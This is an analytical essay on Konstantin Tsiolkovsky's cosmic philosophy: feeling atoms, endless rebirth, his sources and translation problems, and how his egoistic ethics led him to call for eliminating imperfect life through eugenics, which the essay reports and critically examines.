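# Tsiolkovsky's cosmic ethics and the elimination of imperfect life

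## Tsiolkovsky and his philosophical writings

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), the Russian pioneer of rocket theory, believed that all matter can feel, at least in a rudimentary way, and that every atom passes through an endless series of lives. In his view, an atom in a suffering body suffers too, so every atom is at risk of suffering while such bodies exist anywhere. He concluded that rational beings must painlessly end imperfect life throughout the universe and replace it with perfect, happy beings. He thought older civilisations on other planets had already done most of this.

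He called this his "cosmic philosophy" and developed it while working as a provincial schoolteacher. Scarlet fever had left him almost completely deaf as a child. He had four years of schooling at a gymnasium in Vyatka and three years of study on his own, according to *Variants of spelling of the last name and the first name*, a page on tsiolkovsky.org, which collects his writings. Smithsonian Magazine's *Konstantin Tsiolkovsky Slept Here* dates his teacher's certificate to September 1879 and his first post to the following January, when he was 22. He taught mathematics and physics in Borovsk and then, from 1892, in Kaluga, a town about 150 kilometres south-west of Moscow, where he lived until his death. Academic scientists mostly ignored him as an amateur. The Soviet government gave him a lifelong pension in 1921, but he became famous only in his last years.

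That fame rested on his work on rockets. In 1903 he published a mathematical case for reaching space with liquid-propellant engines, years before anyone built one. The historian Hagemeister writes in *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel* that Tsiolkovsky ultimately saw space exploration as a means of perfecting humanity and reaching "eternal bliss". The foreword to Tsiolkovsky's *Prichina kosmosa* ("The Cause of the Cosmos"), a Russian collection published in 1991, reports his statement that he had worked out rocket theory only as an appendix to his philosophical research.

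It is hard to know how literally to take that. In 1911 Tsiolkovsky credited the novelist Jules Verne with giving him the idea of rockets for space travel. The historian Siddiqi (2016), in *Science, Religion and Communism in Cold War Europe*, dates the full philosophical rationale to nearly twenty years after the mathematics. But Tsiolkovsky dated the first draft of his *Ethics, or the Natural Foundations of Morality* (*Этика или естественные основы нравственности*) to 1903, the year of the rocket paper. He probably developed the two projects together, and he later ranked one above the other.

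### Three terms

Monism is the view that everything consists of one kind of thing. Tsiolkovsky points out in the *Ethics* that monists can disagree completely about what that thing is. Materialists believe that only matter exists, and spiritualists that only spirit does, while dualists accept both. Tsiolkovsky himself believed that the single substance was matter that can feel. In a note of September 1932, which appears in the English compilation *The Cosmic Philosophy* (2024), he wrote, "The universe is composed of a single entity, which I call matter".

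Tsiolkovsky called his position panpsychism, the view that all matter has some capacity for feeling. He also called it the purest materialism and, a few pages later, a simplified spiritualism. These labels conflict less than they seem to, because he thought of atoms as material points that obey mechanics but also have a germ of sensitivity, which becomes significant only inside a living body. He usually uses "spirit" to mean an atom of this kind. "Soul" is his word for the workings of a nervous system, and he held that souls die.

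Eugenics is the attempt to improve a human population by controlling who has children. In the early twentieth century it had followers among scientists, politicians and clergy in Europe and America, and Tsiolkovsky had taken it up in print by 1916. His texts describe two routes to a perfect population, selecting parents and removing everything imperfect. This makes it difficult to accept the view of a Kaluga museum staff member, quoted on the spaceflight history site RussianSpaceWeb, that eugenics was not a large part of his philosophy.

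### The texts and their dates

Tsiolkovsky wrote far more philosophy than rocket science. According to the 1991 foreword, he wrote over 400 philosophical works, most of them manuscripts in the archive of the Academy of Sciences. Siddiqi says 68 were published in Tsiolkovsky's lifetime. The foreword mentions only about a dozen booklets between 1914 and 1931, so the two counts presumably use different units.

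He paid for the booklets himself. The title page of the one on self-love carries the words "author's edition" and tells buyers that he keeps the stock of all his publications, with his street address in Cyrillic and again in Latin letters for foreigners. The print runs were tiny and the booklets soon became rarities, although, as Hagemeister notes, the Soviet authorities never banned them. These are the writings that matter most for his ethics:

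- *Ethics, or the Natural Foundations of Morality* survives as a typescript with his corrections. It is the longest statement of the system and contains some of its harshest passages.
- *Grief and Genius* (1916) is a booklet on how a society might find and multiply its most gifted people.
- *Monism of the Universe* came out in 1925 and again, with small changes, in 1931. Siddiqi regards it as the most complete account of the philosophy that he published.
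- *Love for Oneself, or True Self-Love* (*Любовь к самому себе, или истинное себялюбие*, 1928) derives morality from the interests of an atom that will live again.
- *The Will of the Universe: Unknown Intelligent Forces* (1928) treats death as an illusion and the cosmos as the work of a benevolent cause.
- *Scientific Ethics* (*Научная этика*, 1930) belongs to the beginning of that year. In its preface he promises never to leave monism and materiality, and explains that "incorporeal", always in quotation marks, means only thin but organised matter.
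- The short essays of 1932–1935 stayed in the archive when he died. The best known is "The Cosmic Philosophy", dated 8 May 1935, four months before his death. The magazine *Tekhnika – molodezhi* ("Technology for Youth") first printed it in 1981.

The *Ethics* has no single date. The title page of the online edition gives 1902–1903. In the preface, Tsiolkovsky says that he wrote it in 1903 after tragic events in his life (his son Ignaty had killed himself in 1902), corrected it in 1914, and later changed and enlarged it considerably before deciding to publish. He argues at length in it against Einstein's relativity, which did not exist in 1903. Siddiqi dates the finished work to 1918, but parts of the text may be later, since the opening glossary mentions the proton, which Ernest Rutherford named in 1920.

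In 1928 Tsiolkovsky added a remark to the manuscript of the *Ethics* saying that it reflected his thinking of 1903 and that he had since moved on. But he held to its central conclusion and general programme throughout. In a summary of June 1934, also in *The Cosmic Philosophy*, he still holds that there must be nothing imperfect in nature and no suffering, and that reason acts on this by cutting short the agony of evolution and filling the universe with perfect animals. By 1935, however, he might not have stood by every claim that appears only in the *Ethics*.

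Some other well-known ideas attributed to Tsiolkovsky come from second-hand accounts. The prediction that perfected humanity will eventually lose its bodies and turn into radiation comes from his close friend, the biophysicist Aleksandr Chizhevsky, who wrote up their conversations. According to Hagemeister, the first published version of this text, from 1977, differs substantially from the later edition. The text is less trustworthy than a booklet whose publication Tsiolkovsky oversaw.

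### Translations and misprints

Most English readers meet these works on tsiolkovsky.org. According to its introductory page, also titled *The cosmic philosophy*, the site has more than 250 works in Russian, some of them transcribed for the first time from images of the archive, but extremely few of the philosophical ones exist in English. The project's volunteers fill the gap by proofreading machine translations, as they state at the end of the 2024 compilation.

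The translations are readable and mostly clear about the argument, but their individual words and numbers are unreliable. In the compilation's version of the 1935 essay, at least a million billion planets have life as advanced as Earth's. In another English version, on a web page that opens with Tsiolkovsky's *Evaluation of people* (1934), the figure is a million billion billion, so one of the two is wrong by a factor of a billion. Elsewhere in the compilation, "somnas of spirits" surround us, where "somnas" is evidently the Russian *sonmy* ("hosts") left untranslated.

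The difficulty remains in professional translations. The art journal e-flux published an English *Theorems of Life (As an Addendum and Clarification on Monism)* (2015), whose first theorem is that all matter is alive "at its core". In the corresponding heading of the Russian *Теоремы жизни* (2021), matter is alive *v zachatke*, "in germ" or "in rudiment", a weaker claim that agrees with the glossary of the *Ethics*. The second English theorem is that no atom can avoid "a difficult life". The Russian adjective is *slozhnaya*, which here means complex. Every atom will sooner or later belong to a complicated organism. The difference is considerable because Tsiolkovsky thought most such lives were blissful. He rewrote constantly, so the translator may have worked from another version of the text, but if so, the shared title needs a note that the versions differ.

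Some dates are also unreliable. The online edition of *Новая этика (Из монизма)* (2021), "New Ethics (From Monism)", is dated 1826 on its title page, thirty-one years before Tsiolkovsky's birth. This must be a slip for 1926. The website dates *The Living Universe* to 1923, while Hagemeister gives 1918 as the probable date. English titles vary as well. Siddiqi lists the 1928 booklet on self-love as "the Source of Egoism", though the word on the original cover is *istinnoe*, "true". Disputes over the wording of a claim should be settled by the Russian text, which anyone who reads Russian can check because the Russian Academy of Sciences has had Tsiolkovsky's whole personal archive online since 2008.

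### Where the ideas came from

Tsiolkovsky wrote that he had little inclination to bookish philosophy when young, and he claimed few teachers. The *Ethics* gives the clearest evidence of what he thought he owed to others. He says there that the ancient atomism of Democritus expresses his own view almost exactly, except that he takes all atoms to be identical. He also compares his view with that of Leibniz, who built the world out of "monads", indivisible mental units each with its own degree of thought. Tsiolkovsky says that Leibniz's universe would match his own if the monads were simple and passive.

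Of the modern thinkers who may have influenced Tsiolkovsky, the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel is the best attested. Haeckel turned Darwinism into a general philosophy he called monism, and titled one of his lectures *Monism as Connecting Religion and Science*. Tsiolkovsky similarly thought that his own system led to conclusions close to those of religion, without the legends. According to Hagemeister, Tsiolkovsky owned two of Haeckel's books in Russian editions of 1906 and 1913. In the *Ethics*, Tsiolkovsky complains that Haeckel drifted from materialism into mystery. It is less certain that he took his monism from Haeckel, because both editions are later than the first draft.

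The evidence linking Tsiolkovsky to Gustav Fechner, the German physicist and psychologist who ascribed a soul to plants and planets, is weaker than it looks. Siddiqi, citing Hagemeister, states that Tsiolkovsky's library held works by both Haeckel and Fechner, but Hagemeister records ownership only for Haeckel. He says that a Russian translation of Fechner's *Little Book of Life After Death* appeared in 1915, which shows that Tsiolkovsky could have read it.

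Much the same goes for Camille Flammarion, the French astronomer who popularised the idea of inhabited worlds, and for the Bavarian philosopher Carl du Prel. Their books sold widely in Russian around 1900. Du Prel's ideas closely resemble Tsiolkovsky's. He applied natural selection to the heavens, expected humanity to expand into the cosmos, and allowed that inhabitants of another star might already have begun cosmic history. Siddiqi finds his influence clear. Hagemeister, who sets out the parallels in more detail, says only that Tsiolkovsky's ideas on extraterrestrial life "may" have developed from such reading. The more cautious wording seems right, since the evidence is that the ideas are similar and the books were available.

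Theosophy is the most contested of the possible influences on Tsiolkovsky. The Theosophists followed Helena Blavatsky, who taught that a hidden wisdom lies behind all religions and that souls climb through many incarnations towards higher states. Kaluga was their most important Russian centre after St Petersburg, and from 1905 a publishing house there issued their books. Hagemeister is certain that Tsiolkovsky knew this literature. He points to shared phrases such as "cosmic consciousness" and "citizen of the universe", and to some Theosophists' notion of a "permanent atom" that passes from one incarnation to the next. The last parallel is striking, but Tsiolkovsky insisted that there was nothing mystical in his "spirits", and he could have reached the same idea through Democritus and Lucretius. It is safe to say that he lived among Theosophists and borrowed some of their vocabulary, but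 how much of his doctrine he owed to them is an open question.

### Was he a disciple of Fedorov?

Popular accounts often say instead that Tsiolkovsky learned his philosophy entirely from Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian thinker. Fedorov taught that humanity's one common task is to raise the dead. People would use science to gather the scattered particles of everyone who had ever lived, from other planets if necessary, and reassemble their bodies. The resurrected generations would then settle the universe.

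Between 1873 and 1876 the teenage Tsiolkovsky read in the Moscow library where Fedorov worked. In the autobiography that Soviet editors published in 1939, he recalls that he "met" the librarian there, and later writers relied on that word to claim a friendship and an apprenticeship. Siddiqi checked the pencil manuscript, in which Tsiolkovsky writes only that he "noticed" Fedorov and implies that they never spoke. Tsiolkovsky mentions Fedorov nowhere else in his writings. An early biographer who knew Tsiolkovsky well reported, on the family's testimony, that he learned of Fedorov's philosophy from magazine articles as an adult. Siddiqi thinks it more than likely that Tsiolkovsky knew of Fedorov's book. He may also have read Fedorov, who shared his wish to master nature and leave the Earth.

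The doctrines themselves are a stronger reason for doubt. Hagemeister observes that Tsiolkovsky's solution to the problem of death is incompatible with Fedorov's central idea of personal resurrection. Fedorov, for whom the duty of children to their dead parents was the whole of ethics, wanted to bring back particular people, beginning with one's own parents. Tsiolkovsky promised life only to a person's atoms. He wrote in 1935 that we shall live again "each time in a new form and, of course, without memory of the past". In the same essay he argues that praying to dead relatives for help is pointless because the dead, though happy, no longer remember their past or the person praying. He adds that kinship has no meaning after death.

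## Feeling atoms and the continuity of life

Tsiolkovsky's promise of new lives for atoms matters only if atoms can feel and people have a reason to care what their atoms feel later. He argued for both claims until the end of his life, often repeating himself in nearly the same words. His arguments use little physics. In most of them, he tries to work out what follows if all matter is of one kind.

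### Responding and feeling

In *On the Soul, the Spirit and the Cause* (1923), Tsiolkovsky distinguishes two meanings of "sensitivity". People usually mean that a thing reacts to changes around it, as thermometers, barometers and all other bodies do. Tsiolkovsky does not think this shows that a thermometer is alive. He uses the word to mean the capacity to feel something as pleasant or unpleasant.

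*Monism of the Universe* distinguishes "responsiveness" from "sensitivity". The blogger plawiuk (2021), in *Konstantin E. Tsiolkovsky Monism of the Universe*, gives English extracts that define responsiveness as any change of volume, shape, colour or strength caused by temperature, pressure or light, and sensitivity as the ability to sense pleasant and unpleasant things. Tsiolkovsky writes that every particle is responsive and that "we think" it is sensitive too. In his account, an animal stops feeling when it dies, but its body still responds to its surroundings, though less intensely.

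Tsiolkovsky did not always keep to his distinction between responsiveness and life. In *Theorems of Life*, he supports the claim that every particle feels by noting that temperature, pressure and electricity act on dead and living matter alike. This shows only that dead matter is responsive, and he had said in 1923 that responsiveness does not prove life.

Tsiolkovsky had no way of testing an atom for feeling. The *Theorems* distinguish an organism's chemistry, which produces feeling, from its mechanism, which lets others know about it. A calculating machine has the mechanism without the chemistry, while a bacterium has complex chemistry but hardly any mechanism. Neither a bacterium nor an atom can therefore communicate what it feels. If that is right, no observation of an atom can be evidence for or against its having feelings, and the case has to rest on argument.

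### The argument from unity

Tsiolkovsky's main argument that all matter can feel appears in a 1932 note, "My philosophy". Some matter, in living bodies, undoubtedly feels, and if the rest could not, there would be two kinds of matter, whereas he held that there is only one. He adds that matter flows through an organism like water through a river, so dead matter is always becoming living matter. In *Monistic Materialism* (1931) he makes the same argument about hydrogen, from which he thought all the other elements formed. The hydrogen in a stone is the same as the hydrogen in a brain. He concludes that the way atoms combine can change how strong and complex a feeling is, but cannot create feeling.

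But most of what matter does depends on its arrangement. A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen gas can explode, while water, which is made of the same elements, puts out fires. Some matter speaks Russian, but this doesn't imply that hydrogen speaks Russian to a slight degree, only that any hydrogen atom could become part of a Russian speaker. Paul Carus, the editor of the journal *The Monist*, made a similar distinction in the 1890s in arguing against Haeckel. In *Panpsychism and Panbiotism*, Carus does not accept Haeckel's panpsychism and proposes instead that everything "has the ability to live".

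Tsiolkovsky's evidence supports Carus's doctrine better than his own. In *Scientific Ethics* (1930), Tsiolkovsky imagines a sealed transparent vessel containing air, some damp soil, plants and a few people. The plants feed the people, whose waste feeds the soil, so the same matter circulates for ever. This makes it plausible that any matter can take a living form, but it doesn't show that the soil feels anything in the meantime. In 1923 he had said that unorganised particles have mental powers only as a potential that may show itself. By 1931 he was saying that dead matter must already feel, though incomparably less than a brain does. He never quite explains how he got from the first claim to the second.

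Galen Strawson's "Realistic Monism" (2006) offers the best way of filling the gap. We can see how water molecules that slide past one another make up a liquid, but not how unfeeling parts could add up to a pain. Strawson argues that feeling could emerge from wholly unfeeling ingredients only by a kind of miracle, so the ingredients must have had some feeling all along. Tsiolkovsky seems to assume something like this. His critics can reply that our failure to see how feeling emerges from unfeeling matter may only reflect our ignorance.

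The 1932 note also contains a hint of another modern view. In it, Tsiolkovsky lists the attributes of matter as time, space and "force, or the sensation of pleasantness or unpleasantness". Philip Goff and some other philosophers now hold that physics describes only what matter does, and that matter in itself is some form of consciousness. On that view, one thing could be a force from the outside and a feeling from the inside. Tsiolkovsky may have meant this, but he did not explain the "or" between force and sensation.

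Tsiolkovsky's second argument is based on gradual change. In *Sensation, Life and Death* (1934), he starts with the largest animals and goes down to germs that pass through the finest filters, and he sees only differences of degree. Even these germs contain thousands or millions of atoms each. He argues that if a single-celled creature is divided, each part lives, and that atoms could then be removed from a part one at a time. He says life cannot depart all at once, so it must still be there in some simplified form when one atom is left.

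The same reasoning would prove that a single grain of sand is a small heap. Heaps have no sharp lower limit, but a single grain is still not a heap. A defender could answer that feeling, unlike being a heap, has no borderline cases, since it is hard to imagine a creature for which there is no fact about whether it feels anything. Feeling would then have to either begin abruptly, when one particular atom is added, or be present even in single atoms. The argument therefore depends on the premise that feeling has no borderline cases, which Tsiolkovsky never states and philosophers still dispute.

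Tsiolkovsky's arguments make panpsychism a possibility worth taking seriously, which is roughly its standing in philosophy today. His own confidence varied. In the 1923 essay he writes that all matter "probably" has the germ of feeling, and on the next page that panpsychism is impossible to deny.

### Citizens and unions

If atoms feel, it matters what an atom is. Tsiolkovsky (1933), in *Citizens of the Universe*, defines the true atom as an indivisible particle and immediately doubts that science has found one. He uses a particle of ether as a stand-in. (Ether was the thin medium that physicists had once thought carried light. Most of them had abandoned it by then.) Elsewhere he uses the hydrogen atom. He calls the atom an immortal "citizen" of the universe, which joins and leaves unions, and he arranges the known unions in five stages:

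1. A particle of ether, which lasts for decillions of years.
2. A particle of hydrogen, which lasts for trillions.
3. An atom of one of the 92 elements then known.
4. A plant or lower animal.
5. A human or higher being.

The more complex the union, the more its atoms feel and the sooner it falls apart. At the bottom of the scale, the word "feeling" has only a "mathematical value", like the negligible mass of a speck of dust. According to a passage of *Monism* quoted in *Citizen of the universe. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's cosmic philosophy and science fiction*, everything is alive, but by convention we call a thing alive only if it feels enough. In *Scientific Ethics*, life worthy of the name begins only in a brain, and an atom anywhere else is close to nonexistence.

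Tsiolkovsky uses this political vocabulary to explain birth and death. In 1934 he described a person as a union of about 100 trillion cells, and each cell as a union of even more atoms. Birth forms a new union, and death breaks it up but leaves its citizens unharmed. As experimental support, he mentions that cells taken from an animal go on living and multiplying in a suitable medium. If a corpse rots in the open air, its atoms soon enter bacteria and other creatures. If the corpse is cremated, the atoms spend a while in the simpler life of gas and ash before plants take them up.

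Tsiolkovsky therefore holds that a single self exists only in the true atom, not in the animal as a whole. The animal is controlled as a unit, he says, but its parts have feelings and a limited will of their own. The *Theorems* compare the belief that each body contains one being to the French king's belief that he was the state.

### The second Ivanov

Ivanov may grant that his matter will one day belong to Vasilyev but still think that he ends when his body does and that Vasilyev will be somebody else. *Scientific Ethics* answers this objection with a thought experiment. Suppose that nature or human skill made an exact copy of Ivanov out of other matter. Tsiolkovsky calls him the Second Ivanov. Ivanov would feel neither the Second's pain nor his joy. Tsiolkovsky thinks that two beings with the same form can have independent feelings only because they consist of different matter, so the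 capacity to feel must belong to the matter. If someone could remake the mass of Ivanov into Petrov and then into Klimov, the same matter would go on feeling under other names.

Derek Parfit later made a similar case famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where a machine builds a replica of a traveller on Mars while the original is still alive on Earth. Such cases show that having exactly Ivanov's form is not enough to have Ivanov's feelings, so the subject of those feelings cannot be a form in the sense of a pattern that two bodies could share.

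However, the Second differs from Ivanov in more than his matter. He has his own brain, in a different place, and no nerve connects it to Ivanov's. Similarly, if two gramophones are playing copies of the same record and you scratch one copy, the other plays on because there are two performances. This does not show that a performance is a piece of shellac. Someone who thinks Ivanov is a particular process in a particular brain would predict everything that happens in the thought experiment, so it cannot count against that view.

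To choose between matter and process, we need a case in which one continues without the other. Remaking Ivanov into Petrov would be such a case, but Tsiolkovsky just asserts the result. He supports it with a dreamer who believes himself to be Petrov, then Klimov, then a bear and a wolf, while remaining Ivanov throughout. The dreamer keeps more than his matter, though, because the same living brain produces every dream and he may remember them in the morning.

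*Citizens of the Universe* reaches the same conclusion more briefly, arguing that matter must be what feels because nothing else exists. This inference is hasty. A whirlpool consists only of water, but it stays in place while water flows through it, so it isn't any particular quantity of water. A materialist can likewise hold that a mind consists only of matter without being any particular quantity of matter.

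Quantum mechanics also raises a difficulty that Tsiolkovsky could hardly have been expected to see. He held that all true atoms are exactly alike, so the Second's atoms differ from Ivanov's only in being other atoms. Bricks can differ in this way, but in quantum mechanics, swapping two electrons does not produce a new physical state. Some philosophers of physics conclude that there is no fact about which electron is which, though others disagree. If there is no such fact, no future electron could be the very one that is now in Ivanov's brain, and the wandering individual in Tsiolkovsky's doctrine would not exist.

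### The unnoticed gaps

Even if the bearer of feeling is a piece of matter, it spends almost all its time in rocks, gas and stars. Tsiolkovsky knew the objection that a few years of life are nothing beside decillions of years of nonexistence. He repeatedly answered that a sound sleeper does not notice ten hours passing, that someone who has fainted notices even less, and that once the whole organism has fallen apart, nothing is left to notice time at all. In *Wandering of Atoms*, he asks whether the millions of years before this life wearied the reader. The gaps therefore count as zero, and the atom's conscious lives join into one endless life. He thought this life would be happy, since he believed that perfect beings fill nearly all inhabited worlds.

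The claim that every atom lives again and again depends on infinite time. Stars form, burn out and explode, mixing their matter each time. If an atom has at least some fixed chance *p* of entering a brain in each cycle, whatever happened to it before, its chance of never entering one in *n* cycles is at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and over infinitely many cycles the atom will almost certainly enter brains infinitely often. The mathematics is sound, but the physics is doubtful. Tsiolkovsky assumed that the universe always looks roughly the same, while most cosmologists now expect an expanding universe in which star formation eventually ends.

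Setting the feeling of simple matter at zero conflicts with Tsiolkovsky's own argument from unity, in which that feeling is tiny but never nil, and with *Monistic Materialism*, which states that absolute nonexistence does not occur. His argument about gaps works only if the feeling is nil or at least negligible, and by his own figures it might not be. He says in *Wandering of Atoms* that an atom leaving an animal will probably wait several hundred million years before it enters another, and that it may stay in a conscious animal for only days or months. If it waits 300 million years and spends one month in a brain, the wait is 3.6 billion times longer than the stay. So if an atom in rock feels more than one part in 3.6 billion of what it feels in a brain, most of its feeling takes place in rock.

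He could reply that such faint feeling is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, or that its moments never connect into an experience of waiting. The second reply is plausible, but it leaves unexplained what connects the lives on either side of the gap. A patient who wakes from an anaesthetic seems to carry straight on because he remembers the evening before. Tsiolkovsky's atom remembers nothing, so even if it feels no gap, it doesn't feel one life continuing into the next. Napoleon died in 1821, and a child born in 1900 noticed no interval between that death and its own birth, but this does not make the two lives one. They would be one only if they had the same bearer, so the argument again depends on the second Ivanov.

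### When a living body changes its atoms

A living body replaces its matter while its form and mental life continue. In the *Theorems*, Tsiolkovsky compares an animal to the Volga, which keeps its name while its water changes, and he estimates that a body renews its atoms hundreds of times in a lifetime. This replacement is a decisive test of whether feeling stays with the matter. If it does, it should leave the body with the old atoms, but nobody notices it leaving.

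Tsiolkovsky accepted the consequence and called the experience of a continuous life an illusion. On his account, memory is a structure in the brain, and an atom that enters the brain takes on its activity as a gramophone's diaphragm takes on the needle's movement. Even an atom that arrived a few seconds ago "remembers" a childhood that other atoms went through. The atoms now in a young man's body will be gone by the time he dies, so Tsiolkovsky tells him he need not fear the agony of death.

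The figures are too high. Spalding and colleagues (2005) dated the DNA of human brain cells using the radioactive carbon that nuclear tests had left in the air, and found neurons in the cortex to be about as old as the person. Some atoms probably stay for decades. But it would be strange if anything important depended on that. If those atoms had been replaced one by one, with the brain working as before, the person would have noticed no difference.

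In 1781, Immanuel Kant imagined a row of substances, each of which passes its whole state, including its memories, on to the next. The last would remember everything as its own past, although it had not been there. Kant concluded that the sense of being one continuing self cannot prove that one lasting thing underlies it. Tsiolkovsky would agree, and infer that our lives are much shorter than we think. But if a childhood, a career and an old age can form one life without any lasting atom, it seems better to conclude that the persistence of atoms is not what we want when we want to survive.

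In 1934 Tsiolkovsky nearly gave up the point. He writes that no one, however reasonable, could be persuaded that he lives in his body for only a few days, so discussing this kind of "death" is useless, and he turns to the ordinary kind. But the first kind still poses a problem for him. If atoms leave us all the time and we lose nothing we care about, it is hard to see why what happens to them later should console us when we die.

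### How many atoms make one mind

Noema's *The Conscious Universe* quotes the Canadian philosopher William Seager's summary of panpsychism: "At a very basic level, the world is awake." Seager also named the theory's best-known difficulty, the combination problem. If atoms each have feelings of their own, panpsychists must explain how many of them together make up one mind.

William James had stated the problem in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). If you tell each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody will be thinking the whole sentence, however closely you pack the men together and however hard each thinks of his word.

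Tsiolkovsky compares the atoms in a brain to spectators so absorbed in the same play that they forget their private lives and feel only what is in front of them. When the play ends, they leave the hall. This avoids James's problem of how separate feelings could combine into one, because every atom has the whole experience. But it also means that a human head contains an enormous number of subjects, all having the same experience and all believing they are the same person.

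It is difficult to see how an atom could have a man's experience. A spectator follows a play because he has eyes and a brain, and Tsiolkovsky insists that his atom has nothing of the kind. He compares it to a brick, which stays the same in a rubbish heap or a palace. His gramophone analogy is a good one, since one thin plate can reproduce barking, weeping or an orchestra depending on how it vibrates. But a gramophone feeds the whole orchestra into one plate, while a brain spreads its activity over billions of cells, and an atom in one of them meets only what happens nearby. *Scientific Ethics* even says that an atom feels whatever corresponds to the cell it has entered, so it should have the experience of a small part of a neuron, not of a man.

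Current panpsychists have other proposals. Goff has suggested that some relation we do not yet understand bonds small subjects into a larger one. Luke Roelofs, in *Combining Minds* (2019), argues that a whole can share in the experiences of its parts. Others treat the universe as the basic subject and must then explain how it divides into separate minds.

None of these helps Tsiolkovsky much. If atoms bond into a further subject, that subject is the one who reads, worries and hopes, and it ceases to exist when the atoms separate. If they do not, the atoms may be immortal, but the person to whom he offers immortality never existed. He needs the reader to be a single atom, and nothing in the reader's experience suggests this.

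### What remains without memory

Tsiolkovsky regarded the loss of memory as an advantage. In a short note, Tsiolkovsky (1934) contrasts his "scientific immortality" with that of the theosophists and occultists, for whom a pig remains a pig and a thief remains a thief or becomes slightly better. On his own view nothing of the pig or the thief survives to spoil the next life. In 1935 he wondered whether some part of a person's nervous life might survive after all. He decided against it, because animals would then have to keep something too, and because no memory could hold infinitely many past lives. (The second reason rules out a complete record but not a partial one.)

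John Locke considered almost exactly this kind of survival in the chapter on identity that he added to his *Essay* in 1694. He imagined a man who had the same soul as Nestor, who fought at Troy, but no consciousness of anything Nestor did. Locke said that this no more made him the same person as Nestor than if some particles of Nestor's body had become part of his. He took it as obvious that sharing particles was not enough. Leibniz asked what good it would do someone to become king of China if he had to forget everything he had been. Leibniz thought it would be as if God had destroyed the man and created a king in China at the same moment.

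The problem gets worse because the roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms in a human body scatter after death. Tsiolkovsky replies that the matter of our present bodies was once scattered too, and this did not prevent us from being born. That is true, but it shows only that scattered matter can come to life again, not whose life it will be. Ivanov's atoms will end up in a vast number of different creatures, many of them alive at the same time, and none has a better claim than the others to be his next life.

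Bernard Williams gave the best argument on Tsiolkovsky's side in "The Self and the Future" (1970). In his example, someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but that he will first erase all your memories. Most people would still dread the pain. It seems that we can fear a future experience as our own even if we expect to remember nothing when it comes. Tsiolkovsky's example of the dreamer relies on the same intuition, since each dream happens to the dreamer even if he has forgotten the last one. But Williams's victim keeps his body and his living brain. The case suggests that those may matter more than memory, and Tsiolkovsky's atom takes neither with it.

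He could also give up tracking atoms. Arnold Zuboff and Daniel Kolak have defended the view that there is only one subject, equally present in every conscious being, so that all experiences are in some sense mine. *Citizens of the Universe* comes close to this when it says that all atoms share the same destiny. The one-subject view would give each of us the personal stake in every future life that Tsiolkovsky's ethics requires, and neither lost memories nor scattered atoms would count against it. But it would also make the Second Ivanov's pain Ivanov's pain too, which Tsiolkovsky denies at the start of his main argument for the feeling atom.

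## From self-interest to the duty to end all suffering

Tsiolkovsky built his ethics on the interests of the immortal atom. In *Love for Oneself* (1928), Tsiolkovsky writes that it is enough to work out what benefits one atom, because the same thing benefits them all. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. What feels in me is an atom, and it will live in one being after another without end.
2. I cannot choose those beings. Sooner or later my atom may enter any kind of being that exists.
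3. I have reason to want each of those lives to go well, even though I shall remember nothing of this one.
4. So I have reason to want no being to exist in which an atom can suffer.
5. What people do now affects which beings will exist later.
6. So I have reason to work for a world without suffering, and so does everyone else, because all atoms are in the same position.

Tsiolkovsky never numbers the steps, and he mostly takes the third for granted. From the conclusion he draws seven rules. The first is to be as happy as you can. The second forbids violence, and the third is to restrain violent people with as little distress to them as possible, by persuasion or by limiting their freedom. Followers of most moral theories could accept these three rules. But the fourth and fifth are that imperfect people and animals should leave no descendants, which doesn't follow from the six steps above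 alone.

### Self-love and pity

Tsiolkovsky thought his ethics was compatible with self-interest. He writes in *Love for Oneself* that self-love underlies everything we do and that nobody can be blamed for it, but that people misjudge how to look after themselves. Robbers, tyrants and sensualists think they are serving their own interests, but in his view they are spoiling a world in which they will have to live again, so he proposes to call their egoism "egophobia", or self-hatred.

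In *Scientific Ethics* (1930), Tsiolkovsky calls the aim of ending all suffering an expression of "the purest self-love (egoism)". He adds that perfect beings' love for everything that feels comes from true self-love. *New Ethics* (1926) argues in the same way from "advantage", without using the word "egoism". He reasons there that the less imperfect life the cosmos contains, the smaller the chance that an "I" will have to live it, and that the ideal is 100% perfection.

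Pity still has a place in Tsiolkovsky's account. In the history of a typical planet that he describes in *Scientific Ethics*, the leading species first pities its own kind, then the animals, and only later discovers that harming others means harming itself. This discovery justifies pity in a way that even a pitiless person could accept, which seems to be why he wanted an egoistic argument. In the *Ethics*, he remarks that not everyone is born with the high morality of a Plato or a Socrates, so we must derive morality from the general laws of the universe and make it convincing to everybody. He accordingly defends vegetarianism by appeal to both "higher egoism" and mercy, and then says that the mercy is really love for ourselves.

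### The Russian rational egoists

Russian radicals of the 1860s had reasoned similarly. In "The Anthropological Principle in Philosophy" (1860), Nikolai Chernyshevsky argued that people always do what they expect to please or profit them most, and that anyone who calculates properly will find his advantage in the common good. The hero of his novel *What Is to Be Done?* (1863) fakes his own suicide so that his wife can marry the man she loves, and explains afterwards that he was acting in his own interest. This doctrine became known as rational egoism, a label that now covers some very different politics. Denis Lukshin's *Разумный эгоизм как феномен социально-политической действительности* ("Rational Egoism as a Phenomenon of Socio-Political Reality", 2025) compares Chernyshevsky's version with Ayn Rand's.

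The critic Dmitry Pisarev took up the doctrine and wrote that a fully calculating egoism has the same results as the most conscious love of humanity. In his autobiography, Tsiolkovsky recalls that Pisarev made him tremble with joy when he was young, and counts him among his most respected teachers. In the *Ethics*, he also refers to the German materialists Büchner and Vogt, whom Pisarev's generation read, and to Bazarov, the nihilist in Turgenev's *Fathers and Sons* whom Pisarev had championed. Tsiolkovsky disapproves of Bazarov's remark that he looks at the sky only when he is about to sneeze.

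Rational egoists have always struggled to explain why a thief who is never caught shouldn't steal. Chernyshevsky could reply that honest people have more satisfying lives, or that a better society would make theft pointless, but some thieves prosper in society as it is. Henry Sidgwick concluded in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that self-interest and universal benevolence are both reasonable, and that only a moral order in the universe, such as a God who rewards and punishes, could guarantee that they never conflict. Tsiolkovsky's atom is supposed to reconcile the two without any judge, since the thief will later have to live among the sort of people he has helped to produce.

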